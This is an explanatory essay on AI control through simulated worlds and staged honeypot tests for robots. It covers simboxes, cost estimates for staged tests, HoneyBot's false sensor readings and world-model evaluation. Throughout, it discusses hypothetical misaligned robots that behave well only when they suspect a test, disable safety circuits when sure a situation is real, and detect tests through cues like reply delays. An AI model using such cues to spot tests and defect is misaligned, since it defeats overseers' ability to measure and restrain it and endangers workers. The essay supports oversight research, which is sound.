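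They compare the situation to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance that God exists makes belief a good bet. A familiar objection to the wager is that some other god might punish belief. Similarly, some other simulator might be upset if the AI let people live. Meanwhile, the resources people control on Earth are right in front of the AI and would help it expand. Habdank's doctrine tells the AI what the simulators want, but the AI would still need a reason to believe it.

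At least one kind of simulator has a motive to protect people. Matolcsi (2024), *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes that if humanity one day builds a well-behaved superintelligence and settles much of the universe, it should spend a little of its wealth simulating civilisations that are about to build AI. If a simulated AI took over its world but let the people there live freely on Earth, the simulators would reward it with ten real planets. An AI that took over our own world could then not be sure that it wasn't in one of these simulations. Matolcsi agrees with Soares that people with today's technology could not fool such an AI, but thinks far richer descendants could fool one that had only just become able to take over.

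On these terms mercy costs the AI one planet and may earn it ten. Let $m$ be the probability that its world is a simulation whose makers reward mercy, and $h$ the probability that the makers would pay the same price for the opposite. Mercy is then worthwhile if

$$10m > 10h + (1-m-h).$$

If $h$ is zero, $m$ only has to exceed one in eleven, but if $m$ and $h$ are equal, no value of $m$ is high enough. Yudkowsky and Soares see no particular reason to think $m$ is larger than $h$. Matolcsi thinks $m$ is much larger. People who feared for their lives before they succeeded have an obvious reason to build such simulations, he argues, and he finds it hard to think of other simulators who are nearly as likely.

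In comments on Matolcsi's essay, Wei Dai doubted that people today can bind their descendants to give the AI its reward. Lucius Bushnaq pointed out that an AI that had wiped out humanity could also run simulations in which ruthlessness goes unpunished, making it more likely that a young AI is in one of them. If humans had only a small chance of winning, the AI would need far fewer simulations than they would. Matolcsi replied that the reward would take more resources than the simulations, and that an AI would find it hard to offer more than people who were willing to give up many planets to save one.

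Soares objected that the survivors might be too rare to offer the AI an adequate reward. He was reasoning within the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a chance event happens in some branch of reality. If survival required 75 lucky coin flips, only about one branch in $4\times10^{22}$ would contain survivors. Even if they offered everything they had, they would struggle to secure a single star for the people in the other branches. Matolcsi thinks the odds are much better than that, but he concedes that the AI might lose more than a planet by sparing Earth. If doing so slowed its expansion by a year, it could lose as much as one part in a hundred million of everything it could ever reach. He would increase the reward to match that loss.

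*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* describes hypothetical simulators that are even more powerful and can remove evidence of an outside world from the logic and mathematics available inside. The idea is extremely speculative, but it shows that Soares's arguments depend on whether a mind can examine its world more thoroughly than the builders could construct it. A robotics company might therefore be able to fool a robot, though not a superintelligence.

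### A robot in a few rooms

The warehouse robot has a few cameras and joint sensors, and it moves within one building. Its actions will not provoke a billion intelligent reactions. It might speak to a dozen workers in a night, and overseers could generate the workers' replies with a language model or have the workers themselves take part in a staged test. The argument from response therefore barely applies to such a robot unless its operators also connect it to the outside world.

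The argument from simple laws is only slightly stronger. A robot observes events, such as a wheel slipping on dust, rather than the laws of physics behind them. A conventional robotics simulator also starts from the same equations that physicists use, so it lacks the obvious strangeness of Minecraft and differs from reality mainly in what it leaves out. A robot with good instruments and time for careful experiments might find the simulator's shortcuts, but a robot working as a parcel mover has neither the instruments nor the time.

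The argument from size still applies in a reduced form. The robot cannot survey the world, but it can consider whether its building makes sense as part of one. Parcels have senders, workers come from somewhere, and a dented door was once hit by something. In a simulation, overseers have to invent all of this and keep it consistent.

*Achieving AI Alignment through Deliberate Uncertainty in Multiagent Systems* replies to the argument from size. An AI that had known only noughts and crosses would find the video game Skyrim overwhelmingly complex, and the later jump from Skyrim to the real world might seem smaller. An agent that has seen only simpler worlds cannot know how big a jump would show that it had reached the real one.

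Many robot policies start from internet-trained models rather than from scratch, which weakens this reply. A capable successor would start with a detailed idea of how large the world is, and would recognise Skyrim as a game. In the discussion of Dunning K.'s essay, a commenter notes that a simulation has to be isolated to be convincing, because texts from a richer world would not fit what its inhabitants see. Internet training breaks that isolation. But it can also teach a robot that developers test robots in simulation, which the proposal needs it to know.

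The narrowness of a robot's work can be a clue that the work is real. A reader of Soares's essay observed that developers train general models on very broad data, and that users then give them narrow, repetitive work. A robot might practise in a thousand simulated warehouses and then spend three years in one. Overseers could simulate those three years, but the tests would then be nearly as long and monotonous as the job. Another reader pointed out that such differences matter even if the AI never reasons about whether its world is real. A policy may act differently in a setting unlike its training, so good behaviour in simulation would be a poor guide to its behaviour at work.

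The robot might also judge whether its world is real by how competent its makers seem. In another reply to Dunning K., a commenter imagines a superintelligence that inspects its own code, finds a horrible mess, and decides that whoever wrote it could never have faked such a convincing world. A robot that keeps dropping parcels could reason the same way, but its argument would be weaker, since the same company can easily make both clumsy grippers and good simulators.

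Overseers only need to keep the robot's estimate of the probability of a test above the threshold below which it would defect. Suppose that they simulate the open cabinet 1,000 times for each time a technician really leaves it open, and that the robot would gain nine times as much from defecting as it would lose by failing a test. The robot then has reason to hold back unless what it sees is at least about 111 times more likely in reality than in simulation. A robot confined to one building might well not find evidence that strong. But if it stood to gain 999 times what it could lose, almost any evidence of reality would be enough to make defecting worthwhile, and conclusive evidence would be enough however many times they simulated the cabinet.

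Overseers can buy more computers and simulate more cabinets, but Soares expects them to fall behind, because the truth gets harder to hide as the AI gets smarter.

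## The case for simulation as a source of evidence and not a restraint

Soares's objection is weaker against overseers who never try to keep a working robot in doubt. They could use simulated worlds only before release, to find out what a robot does once it has power over others, and refuse to release any that behave badly. If a robot recognised reality as soon as it started work, they would lose nothing, because they would already have their evidence.

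Jacob Cannell worked out a detailed version of this idea in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022). A simbox, short for simulation sandbox, is a closed virtual world in which developers raise and test an AI. LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment". Cannell hopes to produce agents that adopt other people's values or increase those people's power to act. He was writing about AI with roughly human abilities across the board, not robots in particular.

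### Testing to learn and testing to deter

Tests can deter a robot only if it knows about them, but they work best as measurements when it never thinks of them. Cannell explains why with a religious analogy. An agent that thinks its life is a test, with a reward in an afterlife, has a selfish reason to behave well, so its overseers cannot tell whether it is kind or merely prudent.

The agent that cares only about getting away with one bad act has a 37% chance of passing all 99 tests if it knows about them. If it had never heard of tests, it would defect in the first one, and the overseers would catch it.

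Overseers should therefore announce their tests if they want to deter misbehavior, but keep quiet about them if they want to measure how an AI behaves. Habdank would teach AI systems that a higher power is judging them. Cannell considers this belief contamination, and thinks keeping it out of a simulated world is a bigger problem than preventing escapes. If some religion is unavoidable, he would prefer one whose gods ignore kindness, and he mentions the Aztec paradise for people killed by lightning or drowning.

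If developers test a robot that doesn't know about the tests, then tell it about them on release to restrain it, the released robot will know something the tested robot did not. It might become more cautious, or it might learn to look for tests.

### Life inside a simbox

Developers start with a design for a mind's architecture, way of learning and training. They raise agents of this design in a simulated world, or simbox, which has its own history and is set in the distant past or a fantasy kingdom. An early simbox could be a text adventure run by a language model, and a later one might resemble Minecraft. The agents have no words for computation or simulation. They spend their whole lives in this world, and most of what they learn stays there.

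A simbox does not have to look like our world, because the agents inside it have never known any other. In Cannell's example, an agent raised in a cartoon would have no more reason to accept our world as real than a person would have to accept one with four spatial dimensions. The sim-to-real gap makes it very hard to imitate a warehouse convincingly, but an agent that has seen only the simulation cannot use that gap to recognize a simbox.

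The developers then arrange situations in which an agent's interests conflict with those of others. Panels of human judges score what it does and can inspect its thoughts and past. The agent never learns its scores, so it cannot learn to please the judges. The simulation has magic instead of technology, so developers can include a counterpart to nuclear weapons without teaching the agents physics.

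In the most elaborate test, one agent gains power over its world. It can either rule forever at the other agents' expense or give up its own life to bring them all back to life and empower them permanently. The developers can copy the other agents out of several such worlds and ask them which winner's world they would rather return to.

Cannell expects scores to fluctuate as agents grow up, since selfish children can become generous adults, so a single result means little. The developers drop poor designs, adjust promising ones and repeat the process with more capable agents. In the end, they usually take only the design out of the simbox and train a new agent of that design on real-world knowledge. Cannell would release an individual that passed the tests only if the expected benefit justified the risk.

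### What ignorance costs

Developers need many exploratory training runs to arrive at a good design, whether or not they use simboxes. Cannell argues that if all of these runs take place in simboxes, safety adds only one more, the final run outside. With 50 exploratory runs, that would add 2% to the cost. He says the simulated world takes little computing because most of the computing goes into the agents' minds. In reply to a reader, he estimated that the extra run would cost less than $10 million at 2022 prices.

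The reader was not convinced, arguing that developers can get the internet's text with little effort, while a closed world has to produce its own conversations, books and customs, which might mean simulating a whole society for years. Cannell answered that agents generate their own experience by living. He thought about 20 years of it might be enough, and that developers could collect it a hundred times faster by running many copies in parallel. He cited VPT, an AI system that learned to play Minecraft expertly from the equivalent of ten years of human play. But VPT relied on play that people had already produced, so the example supports the reader's point more than his.

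In *Blog post review*, McCluskey (2022) is friendlier to simboxes but also worries about how much computing they need. He thinks a simulated village would probably reveal many kinds of psychopathy, but that testing how an agent treats outsiders requires a bigger society. A world with few resources might also make an agent less ambitious than it would be in ours. Cannell would reduce the computing by simulating in detail only what the agents observe, as video games do. McCluskey still expects the method to fail by default, either because it needs too much computing to be competitive or because developers release agents after too little testing.

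The cost argument also assumes that developers would explore in simulated worlds anyway. Cannell was thinking of DeepMind, whose agents progressed from Atari games towards Minecraft, and he doubted that the current form of the architecture behind language models would lead to general intelligence. A robotics company that builds on internet-trained models would have to run simbox research as a second programme while its competitors sold robots, and that programme would need its own $N$ runs.

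One final run is also weak evidence that a design is safe to release. Suppose developers train 20 separate agents of the same design and all of them behave well. At the usual 95% confidence level, the developers still cannot rule out that the design goes wrong up to 14% of the time. To get that down to 1%, they would need about 300 clean runs, which could cost $3 billion at $10 million each. They also cannot save money by counting every agent in a shared run as a separate trial, because Cannell expects the agents in a run to share most of their learned skills and memories.

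### When a good result misleads

A simbox could fail if outside knowledge leaks in. Cannell wants to use language models to fill in the landscapes and minor characters, and perhaps human players to guide the first agents. Either could introduce the idea of a computer, so the developers have to filter everything they contribute.

Cannell thinks an agent would learn little from a stray hint that its world is simulated. He compares it to a genius raised in a village in 400 BCE, who might at best become a Plato but would more likely become a farmer. He admits that Plato came vaguely close to the idea of a simulated world. A superintelligence might infer roughly what the outside world is like from one short life, but Cannell estimates that this would take as much computing as a civilisation, and its overseers would notice.

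McCluskey thinks Soares's arguments about stock markets and origins are far-fetched for an agent in a simbox. The agent wouldn't have enough computing power to tell a real market from a fake one, and the simulated world's magic could include a coherent account of where the agent came from. He worries more about ordinary ways a simbox might make an agent look safe when it isn't.

An agent that did guess could stage its results. Suppose that half of all designs are misaligned, that aligned designs always pass, and that a misaligned design passes only if its agents guess, which happens for a share $s$ of them. A design that passes is then misaligned with probability

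$$\frac{s}{1+s}.$$

That is 9% if one misaligned design in ten guesses that it is in a simulation, and 33% if half of them do. Repeating the test won't help much if the same designs guess every time. The overseers could inspect the agents' minds, but Cannell thinks doing this for every important decision may be too expensive. Bad behaviour is more informative than good behaviour, but it is still imperfect evidence, because an agent that thinks its victims are unreal may treat them as people treat characters in a video game.

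Steven Byrnes (2022), in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, argues that keeping agents ignorant of computers helps to contain them in the simbox but also makes the simbox unlike the world outside. Even if no agent ever guesses that it is in a simulation, the same training method might produce an aligned agent inside and a misaligned one outside. For example, agents of one design might learn to care about anything that talks. That works well in a simulated kingdom where everything that talks has a mind, but in our world they would also care about answering machines and chatbots.

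In a reply that Byrnes includes in the essay, Cannell argues that people born in the year 2000 are about as well aligned as people born in the year 0, so any useful method should still work after a change this large. That is fair evidence that new knowledge need not ruin a person's character. But an AI that learns about computers may discover that it can copy itself and rewrite its own mind, which a person can't do. Cannell adds that a simbox could include analogues of technological ideas where necessary. Byrnes regards the step of first learning about computation as dangerous, hard to reason about, and risky to try out even in a simbox.

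He still supports simboxes, and wants people to start building the tools and planning the tests now. He would use them as an extra layer of protection for developers who already have a theory of why their design should be safe and where it might fail, so that they can aim the tests at the likely failures. Cannell responded that developers may want a theory but mostly have to settle for tinkering, which is how deep learning advanced. But tinkering is riskier when the aim is safety, because developers who try enough designs will eventually find an unsafe one that passes by luck. If one unsafe design in 20 passes, a team that tries 60 unsafe designs should expect to approve three.

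### Robots that start from the internet

Cannell argues elsewhere that an AI trained on the internet is hard to contain, and therefore hard to test. This is a serious problem for robotics, because vision-language-action models start with that kind of training. The internet contains robot manuals, guides to simulators, films about artificial worlds and essays about baiting AI systems with fake opportunities. Developers who want a robot to be ignorant of these things now have to remove knowledge that their usual methods put in.

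Commenters on *An Uncanny Prison*, an essay about confining an AI in a simulated world, disagree about whether a simulation could fool an AI well enough to be useful. One argues that this may be impossible for most AI systems because they will contain a language model, and developers cannot feasibly remove its enormous amount of data about what the real world should look like. Another replies that a careful simulation could be accurate enough if overseers ran it in short stretches, especially if it consisted only of text. The same commenter suggests that if a model were too clever to fool, overseers could handicap it by adding noise to its internal activity.

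The commenters were not discussing robots, and a text-only world is of little use for testing a policy that needs camera images. Adding noise to any AI also alters the system being tested. If a robot leaves the cabinet alone while noise is being added to its reasoning, its overseers learn less about what it would do without the noise.

A policy can train on text about tests without using it when it acts. Today's policies probably never connect an unlocked cabinet with an essay about honeypots, so overseers can learn a good deal about them from simulated worlds, including those generated by a learned model. But these policies are also unlikely to scheme, so there is little for a honeypot to expose. A later policy that thought before it acted would be more worth testing, but it would also be more likely to suspect a test.

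A robot trained without internet data would lose much of what makes it useful. The 10,000 hours of demonstrations used to train π0 amount to little more than a year of continuous experience. In that time, a robot would encounter few of the objects in a busy warehouse or the ways people phrase a request. Its ignorance would also make it less safe in everyday work, since it might not know that a skull on a drum means poison. A robot raised in a world of magic would be even worse off, because it would never have heard of forklifts, barcodes or lithium batteries. It would have to learn about them in its final training, along with computers, and its good record in the simbox would then be least useful for predicting what it did next.

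Developers could instead remove only the material about simulators and AI testing, and keep the material about forklifts and warning labels. They would have to find every film review and news story that mentions these subjects. Even then, a capable robot that knew companies crash-test cars and hold fire drills could probably guess that they test robots too.

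## Can physical tests be staged often enough?

Overseers who only want to deter a robot needn't worry about what it has read, but they must pay for every test they stage in a real building. A computer could simulate ten thousand open cabinets overnight, while staging just one ties up a site, a working robot and several people.

### What goes into a staged test

To stage the open cabinet, an engineer moves the real emergency-stop circuit elsewhere, so that the workers stay protected, and installs a dummy that looks and feels the same. The open interlock needs a believable cause, such as a repair that a technician actually began that evening. Hidden cameras record the test, and an observer in another room can cut the robot's power if it does something nobody planned for.

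Tests that involve people are harder to stage. To learn whether a robot would push past a worker who tried to switch it off, overseers need an actor it cannot hurt or a dummy it will mistake for a person. Afterwards, someone has to replace whatever the robot broke and decide whether it tampered with the circuit or bumped into it by accident. If the robot will remember the test, the overseers also have to explain to it why the incident had no consequences.

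Nobody hides the safety stop in ordinary trials, but in a honeypot, a person standing by with a hand on the switch would reveal the test. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) first run each new policy with a trained evaluator ready to step in. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, let operators end any trial that risked damage. The researchers stopped testing one policy on a drawer task after a single trial, and another on a microwave task after nine.

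### What ordinary trials cost

A honeypot costs at least as much as an ordinary trial. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) reports that a full evaluation of OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, took more than 2,500 trials and 100 hours of labour, or about 2.4 minutes per trial. *RoboDojo* (2026) used a standardised station to complete 180 trials in 202 minutes, including scene resets. At the wage of $7.25 an hour that *SUN* (2026) assumes for remote robot operators, the labour for an OpenVLA trial costs about 29 cents.

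More careful trials take more work. Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) reports 1,800 real-world trials, with 50 for each combination of task, policy and test condition. The evaluators did not know which policy they were running, and they arranged each scene by hand to match a reference image laid over the camera's view. Other staff rechecked about 27% of a larger set of nearly 2,700 trials and found a 2.31% discrepancy in the recorded successes. At that rate, 1,000 honeypots would produce about 23 disputed verdicts. The number would probably be higher, because judging whether a robot meant to open a cabinet is harder than judging whether it sliced an apple.

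Overseers also need to vary the tests, or the robot will learn to recognize them. Atreya and colleagues ran 4,284 trials at seven universities. Nguyen and colleagues employed up to 30 full-time operators and made 5,699 paired comparisons in 41 days at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories. But *From Rollout to Reset* (2026) points out that sharing the work among institutions produces more trials without reducing the labor per trial, because a person still has to attend each one. Many researchers make do with far fewer trials. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), for example, uses a strict limit of 100.

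Wages are only part of the cost. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, recorded the time, joint movement and human help that a small robot arm needed for each attempt at a task. When they let the arm retry failed attempts, it needed more human help, mostly because it knocked cubes out of reach. *Physical AI* also counts tool changes, takeovers and maintenance, and recommends including failed attempts in the cost of each success. Overseers should likewise include honeypots that a robot recognises or passes without noticing in the cost of each convincing test. If only half of the tests are convincing, that cost doubles.

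Present robots are also too clumsy for many honeypots. When Nguyen and colleagues tested systems without task-specific training, none succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category of task. A robot trying to disable a circuit might drop the screwdriver, so overseers would have to look for attempts as well as successes. However, in 901 paired trials, three general-purpose AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, made slightly more progress on average than specialised robot policies. The models best able to reason about tests are therefore already about as good at controlling robots as specialised ones.

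### HoneyBot, a robot with false readings

Only the last step at the cabinet is dangerous, so overseers could let the robot act for real until then and fake the rest. *HoneyBot*, by Irvene, Formby and colleagues, describes a robot that does this to trap human hackers, who connect over a network and cannot see it. Its software checks every command. The robot carries out safe commands and sends back its true sensor readings. When a command is unsafe, the robot does not carry it out, and the software invents the readings it would have produced.

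In their example, an intruder orders a military drone into a no-fly zone. The drone stays in permitted airspace and reports false coordinates. The false readings have to agree with the command and with each other, so a reported change in distance has to fit the reported speed.

Irvene, Formby and Beyah (2019), in *On Evaluating the Effectiveness of the HoneyBot*, tested the idea on 40 people, nearly all aged 18 to 26. Each participant used a web page to drive a small wheeled robot through a maze. The page showed a drawing of the maze and readings from the robot's collision sensor, compass, two distance sensors and thermometer. Participants had 75 seconds to plan a route and 60 seconds to drive it. The researchers promised them $5 for taking part, or $10 if they finished in time.

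Danger signs on the drawing marked shortcuts, and participants had to take at least one to finish in time, though elsewhere the paper gives the minimum as two. Participants were told only to consider all possible routes. The real 10-by-12-foot maze had walls where the drawing had signs. When a participant drove through a sign, the real robot stopped, while the robot on the screen broke through and kept going.

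Every reading from then on was false. The researchers had recorded sensor readings at 60 places in the maze, so they could supply plausible values for wherever the robot was supposed to be. They marked the crossing with a hit on the collision sensor and zeros on the distance sensors.

Fourteen of the 40 participants drove through a sign. The researchers asked participants to rate how accurate the readings had seemed, from 1 to 5. The average rating from all 40 for the whole experiment was 3.58, and the average from the 14 for the period after they crossed was 3.86. Irvene and colleagues conclude that HoneyBot fools people who break the rules, although they warn that the sample was small and that participants may not have answered truthfully.

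The result is weaker than that conclusion suggests. In the survey, participants reported whether the readings seemed accurate, not whether they were real, and they had no particular reason to suspect a fake. They had never driven this robot before, so they didn't know what its true readings looked like, and they were in a hurry.

A robot's own policy would be harder to fool than the participants were. They saw only a few numbers and a drawing, so the researchers never had to fake a camera image. An onboard policy receives images and joint readings together and has learned how they change when the robot moves. It would also have months to learn the true readings, whereas the participants had one minute. Irvene and colleagues recommend checking whether false replies arrive with a different delay from true ones. A slow web page could hide this difference from a person, but a robot that corrects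 its movements many times a second might detect it.

Overseers control the cables and software that carry everything the robot's policy senses. This gives them an advantage because the policy, unlike a visitor to the building, has no independent way to look at the scene.

### The handover to false sensing

The switch from true to false readings was easy to hide in the maze, because the robot had just broken through a barrier and nobody would expect smooth data. At the cabinet, the first false image has to continue from the last true one, with the same shadow on the door and the arm at the same point in its reach. The real arm then stays still while the false readings show it moving. Its motors stay cool and its battery drains too slowly, so the software has to falsify the temperature and battery readings too.

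Overseers can avoid most of this if they only want to know whether the robot will reach for the switch. If it leaves the cabinet alone, they never have to fake a reading. If it reaches for the switch, they can cut its power and take it out of service. They need convincing false readings only if they want to see what it does next, such as whether it tries to hide what it did.

False alarms are harder to handle. If the robot was only trying to close the door, the overseers will want to send it back to work, which means a second handover, from simulated readings to real ones. The robot remembers shutting the door, but the door is open and its body is standing a metre away with one arm raised. The overseers can move the body and shut the door before they restore the real readings, but the robot's clock and battery also have to match what it remembers.

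### Why a test can't be as dangerous as the real thing

A test has to prevent the harm it appears to permit, which is why the dummy circuit and HoneyBot's false readings are necessary. In real work, a robot that can do anything useful can usually do some damage too. AI safety researchers call this difference between tests and deployment the safe-to-dangerous shift. Better props can't remove it, because even if a dummy circuit has the right weight and hum, an engineer can't let the safety of everyone in the building depend on it.

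The shift also makes it hard to find out how good a disguise is. Overseers could stage one mock test and one mock period of real work, then see whether the robot behaves differently. But both would be safe, so a robot that couldn't tell them apart might still recognise a real chance to do harm. Overseers could get direct evidence only by giving a robot they don't trust such a chance.

Much of the worry about staged tests concerns evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test. Deployment awareness, the ability to recognise real work, is more dangerous for a scheme that relies on doubt, because a robot with conclusive evidence that a situation is real no longer has any doubt to restrain it. If a fleet met 10,000 real opportunities to misbehave a year and could recognise 1% of them with certainty, no number of staged tests would restrain it in those 100 cases.

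In *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?*, Vojta Kovařík and colleagues argue that a capable AI can recognise a situation as real when faking it would cost more than any tester would pay. Tests tend to cost more to stage when a robot has more power, so robots are likely to stop being uncertain first in the situations where they could do the most harm.

Overseers can also make real work more like the tests by making it safer. Suppose they gave every real cabinet a hidden backup circuit that kept the emergency stops working if someone disabled the visible one. Tampering would then be harmless both in tests and at work, and a robot that discovered the backup couldn't use it to tell which setting it was in.

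### Covert tests on people

Employers and researchers have long run covert tests on people, who seldom notice them. Health researchers send trained actors, known as standardised patients, to clinics with invented complaints. The clinicians don't know when to expect them. This matters because, as *Incognito standardized patients for studying healthcare stigma* explains, people may behave differently when they know they are being observed. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* reviews three reports in which clinicians recognised about 3% of these patients.

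*Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine* describes ten students who consulted doctors in China remotely after a week of training. It puts the detection rate at zero because no doctor voiced suspicion. But a doctor may have had doubts and kept quiet, and a scheming robot would have a much stronger reason to do so.

The actors in *Unannounced standardized patients* earned $25 an hour and trained for seven hours each. The researchers recruited at least four actors for each of four invented cases. If no actor learned more than one case, training wages came to at least $2,800, or about $47 for each of the 60 visits. This excludes the cost of trainers, practice visits and debriefings. The hardest part was finding an actor who was free on the right day. *Using Unannounced Standardized Patients to Assess the Quality of Tuberculosis Care* describes a more demanding effort in Pakistan,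 where researchers trained 32 recruits over two months and used 23 of them.

Standardised patients are easy to stage partly because clinic staff expect strangers with complaints. An actor needs only a story, which seems ordinary among those of hundreds of real patients. A warehouse should have very few open safety cabinets, so each staged one is more conspicuous and needs more explanation.

Airport security tests show how staff can accidentally reveal that a test is under way. In these tests, undercover inspectors try to carry threat objects through passenger and baggage screening (GAO, 2008). In 2019, GAO, the US government's audit office, reported that a central team's testing process produced good information, but that tests run by local airport staff were less reliable. One possible reason is that the test coordinator's presence at the checkpoint warned the screeners. An operator with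 thousands of robots would also have to rely on local staff, and a robot could learn to recognise a coordinator as easily as a screener could.

### The bill for a fleet

Suppose an operator has 10,000 robots, and each gets one real high-stakes chance to misbehave a year. The operator stages nine such chances for every real one, which is enough to deter a robot that stands to gain less than nine times what it could lose. That requires 90,000 tests a year. At an assumed $5,000 each, they cost $450 million, or $45,000 per robot.

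A price of $5,000 is reasonable. Six people working for eight hours at $50 an hour cost $2,400, and another 20 hours of planning and review cost $1,000. That leaves $1,600 for props, repairs and the work that the robot misses. Testing the whole fleet would take about 6.1 million hours of labour a year, which is full-time work for nearly 3,500 people. One worker for every three robots would be hard to justify when the robots are supposed to save labour.

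Staging the tests is a bigger obstacle than running enough of them. The operator would have to run about 250 tests a day, and Nguyen and colleagues averaged about 280 ordinary trials a day in their paired comparisons alone. But their operators did not need hidden cameras, dummy circuits or a cover story.

The cost rises quickly as the temptation gets stronger. If the robots would gain almost 99 times what they could lose, the operator would need 990,000 tests a year, which would cost $4.95 billion. Each robot would then come across a staged opening about twice a week. The human workers would see them too, and might stop reporting open cabinets because they assumed every one was a test.

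Catching a bad policy is much cheaper than restraining one, because the whole fleet runs the same software. If a policy defects in 1% of tests, 300 tests have a 95% chance of catching it and cost $1.5 million. Catching a more cautious policy that defects in 0.1% of tests would take about 3,000 tests and cost $15 million. The operator would have to run them before release, since the cautious policy would otherwise defect at about ten real openings a year.

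Choosing the most informative comparisons can reduce the number of tests further. Nguyen and colleagues used this method to rank policies reliably after 400 to 500 trials instead of roughly 1,000. This might help an operator find a bad policy sooner, but it does not reduce the number of tests needed for deterrence.

### How to lower it

The operator could change the price of each test, the number of tests, or both. These figures are also assumed:

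| Change | Tests a year | Cost per test | Annual bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90,000 | $5,000 | $450 million |
| Shared mock sites | 90,000 | $550 | $50 million |
| Tests inside ordinary work | 90,000 | $100 | $9 million |
| Nine in ten real openings removed | 9,000 | $5,000 | $45 million |
| Openings removed and tests inside ordinary work | 9,000 | $100 | $0.9 million |

The second row assumes 25 mock warehouses that each cost $2 million a year and run ten tests a day. Automation could make such sites practical. Zhou and colleagues trained a policy to put objects back after each trial and an image classifier to judge the result. A new test station took one to three hours of human effort to set up, and could then run 500 trials a day with about three human interventions.

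But their robot arm always stood at the same table, and it didn't matter if the arm recognised it. A robot that travelled to a mock warehouse would have an obvious clue that it was being tested, especially if it or another robot in the fleet remembered an earlier visit. The operator could make the clue less useful by doing some real work at each site, but would lose some of the savings.

Tests run during ordinary work require no travel. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* describes an example from airport security, in which software projects fictional guns or explosives onto the X-ray images of real bags and managers see whether the screener notices. Little besides the image has to be staged, because the queue, the machine and the bag are all real.

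An operator could do the same with a robot's camera images if the test only required the robot to look, such as a test of whether it reports a blocked fire exit. If the robot reached out to touch the projected object, the operator would also need to fake the readings from its hand. Physical tests can also be cheap once the safeguards are in place. If every cabinet already had a backup circuit and a camera, a technician would only have to leave the door unlocked. The $100 price in the table excludes the cost of installing the circuits and cameras.

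These savings apply only to openings that are easy to make safe. Robots that handle medicines, drive lorries or work close to people would also meet openings that no backup circuit could make harmless. Tests with unlocked cabinets would not make these robots doubt that such openings were real.

Preventing real openings is usually the better investment. At the original price, each opening the operator prevents saves nine tests, or $45,000 a year, which would pay for a better lock or an alarm that sounds whenever the cabinet is open. A lock also stops a robot that is certain its surroundings are real.

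Some openings will remain, and the operator can stage only those it has thought of. If a contractor leaves a control panel exposed in a way no one foresaw, the operator will have staged no such panels to make the robot hesitate. Generated worlds could offer many more kinds of opening at a much lower cost, but only if the robot took them for real.

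## Can a generated world pass for reality to a robot?

To present a robot with a new kind of opportunity in a generated world, an overseer can use an image editor to make a cabinet door in a photograph appear open. A video model then generates what the robot's cameras would record as it moves towards the cabinet. The overseer doesn't have to install a dummy circuit or hide an observer in the next room. Engineers already test robots this way, but they want to know how well a policy works, so they have little reason to ask whether the robot could tell that the world is generated.

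### The loop between the policy and the video model

The video models that engineers use for this are called action-conditioned world models. A test run goes like this:

1. The overseers give the policy a starting image from each camera and an instruction.
2. The policy returns a short series of movements.
3. The world model takes these movements and the images so far, and generates the images that the cameras would record next.
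4. The policy receives the generated images in place of real ones and chooses its next movements.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the task ends. In symbols, the policy $\pi$ picks an action $a_t$ from the latest image $o_t$ and the instruction $\ell$, and the world model $M$ draws the next image from a probability distribution:

$$a_t=\pi(o_t,\ell),\qquad o_{t+1}\sim M(\,\cdot\mid o_0,\dots,o_t,\;a_0,\dots,a_t).$$

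Only the first image has to come from a real camera. The model generates the rest, so a small mistake in one image carries over into the next.

A conventional physics engine instead keeps a record $x_t$ of where every object is and how it is moving. It updates the record with equations, $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,a_t)$, and draws the scene from it, $o_t=g(x_t)$. A parcel behind the robot stays in the record, so it is still there when the robot turns round. A video model works only from earlier images, so the parcel may have changed colour or vanished.

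The drawback of a physics engine is that people have to build everything in it. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, say that matching the engine's images to a real scene can take experts months, and that soft objects and people are very hard to simulate.

Engineers can also scan a real scene and add physics to the scan. For *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) filmed a robot's workspace with a phone. Software turned the film into a cloud of soft-edged coloured blobs, called Gaussians, which a computer can redraw from any viewpoint. To simulate how objects move, they modelled each one as a set of small weights joined by springs, and adjusted the springs until the object moved as it had in a video of a person handling it. The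 resulting simulation looks like the real room and records where things are, but someone has to scan every room and every object.

### What Google DeepMind's study found

Choromanski and colleagues started with Veo 2, Google's general video generator, and trained it further on recordings of robots. Their robot has two arms and four cameras: one above the table, one at the side and one on each wrist. The model generates all four views as a single tiled picture, which helps keep them consistent. The policies were eight versions of a Gemini Robotics model that plans one second of movement at a time.

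The researchers made 80 test cases from five tasks by varying the object positions, the backgrounds and the wording of the instructions. Some instructions contained spelling mistakes or were in another language. Each generated run lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether the robot had succeeded. They then ran the same cases on real robots. The whole study included more than 1,600 real trials.

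The generated runs ranked the eight policies accurately. Their predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones but were too low. A developer could still use them to choose between two policies, but not to determine how often the chosen policy would fail.

A harder test used scenes that were not in the policies' training data. An image editor added a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to pick up, and the researchers then recreated the edited scenes with real props. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that new objects would reduce success the most and soft toys the least. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect rising linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship. This result is encouraging but imprecise, because the test compared only four kinds of change.

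Choromanski and colleagues also report a ranking error of 0.06 for this test. For each condition, they find the largest real difference in success rate between it and any condition the simulator misranked against it, then average those differences. The average was about six percentage points, so the simulator generally misranked only conditions of similar difficulty.

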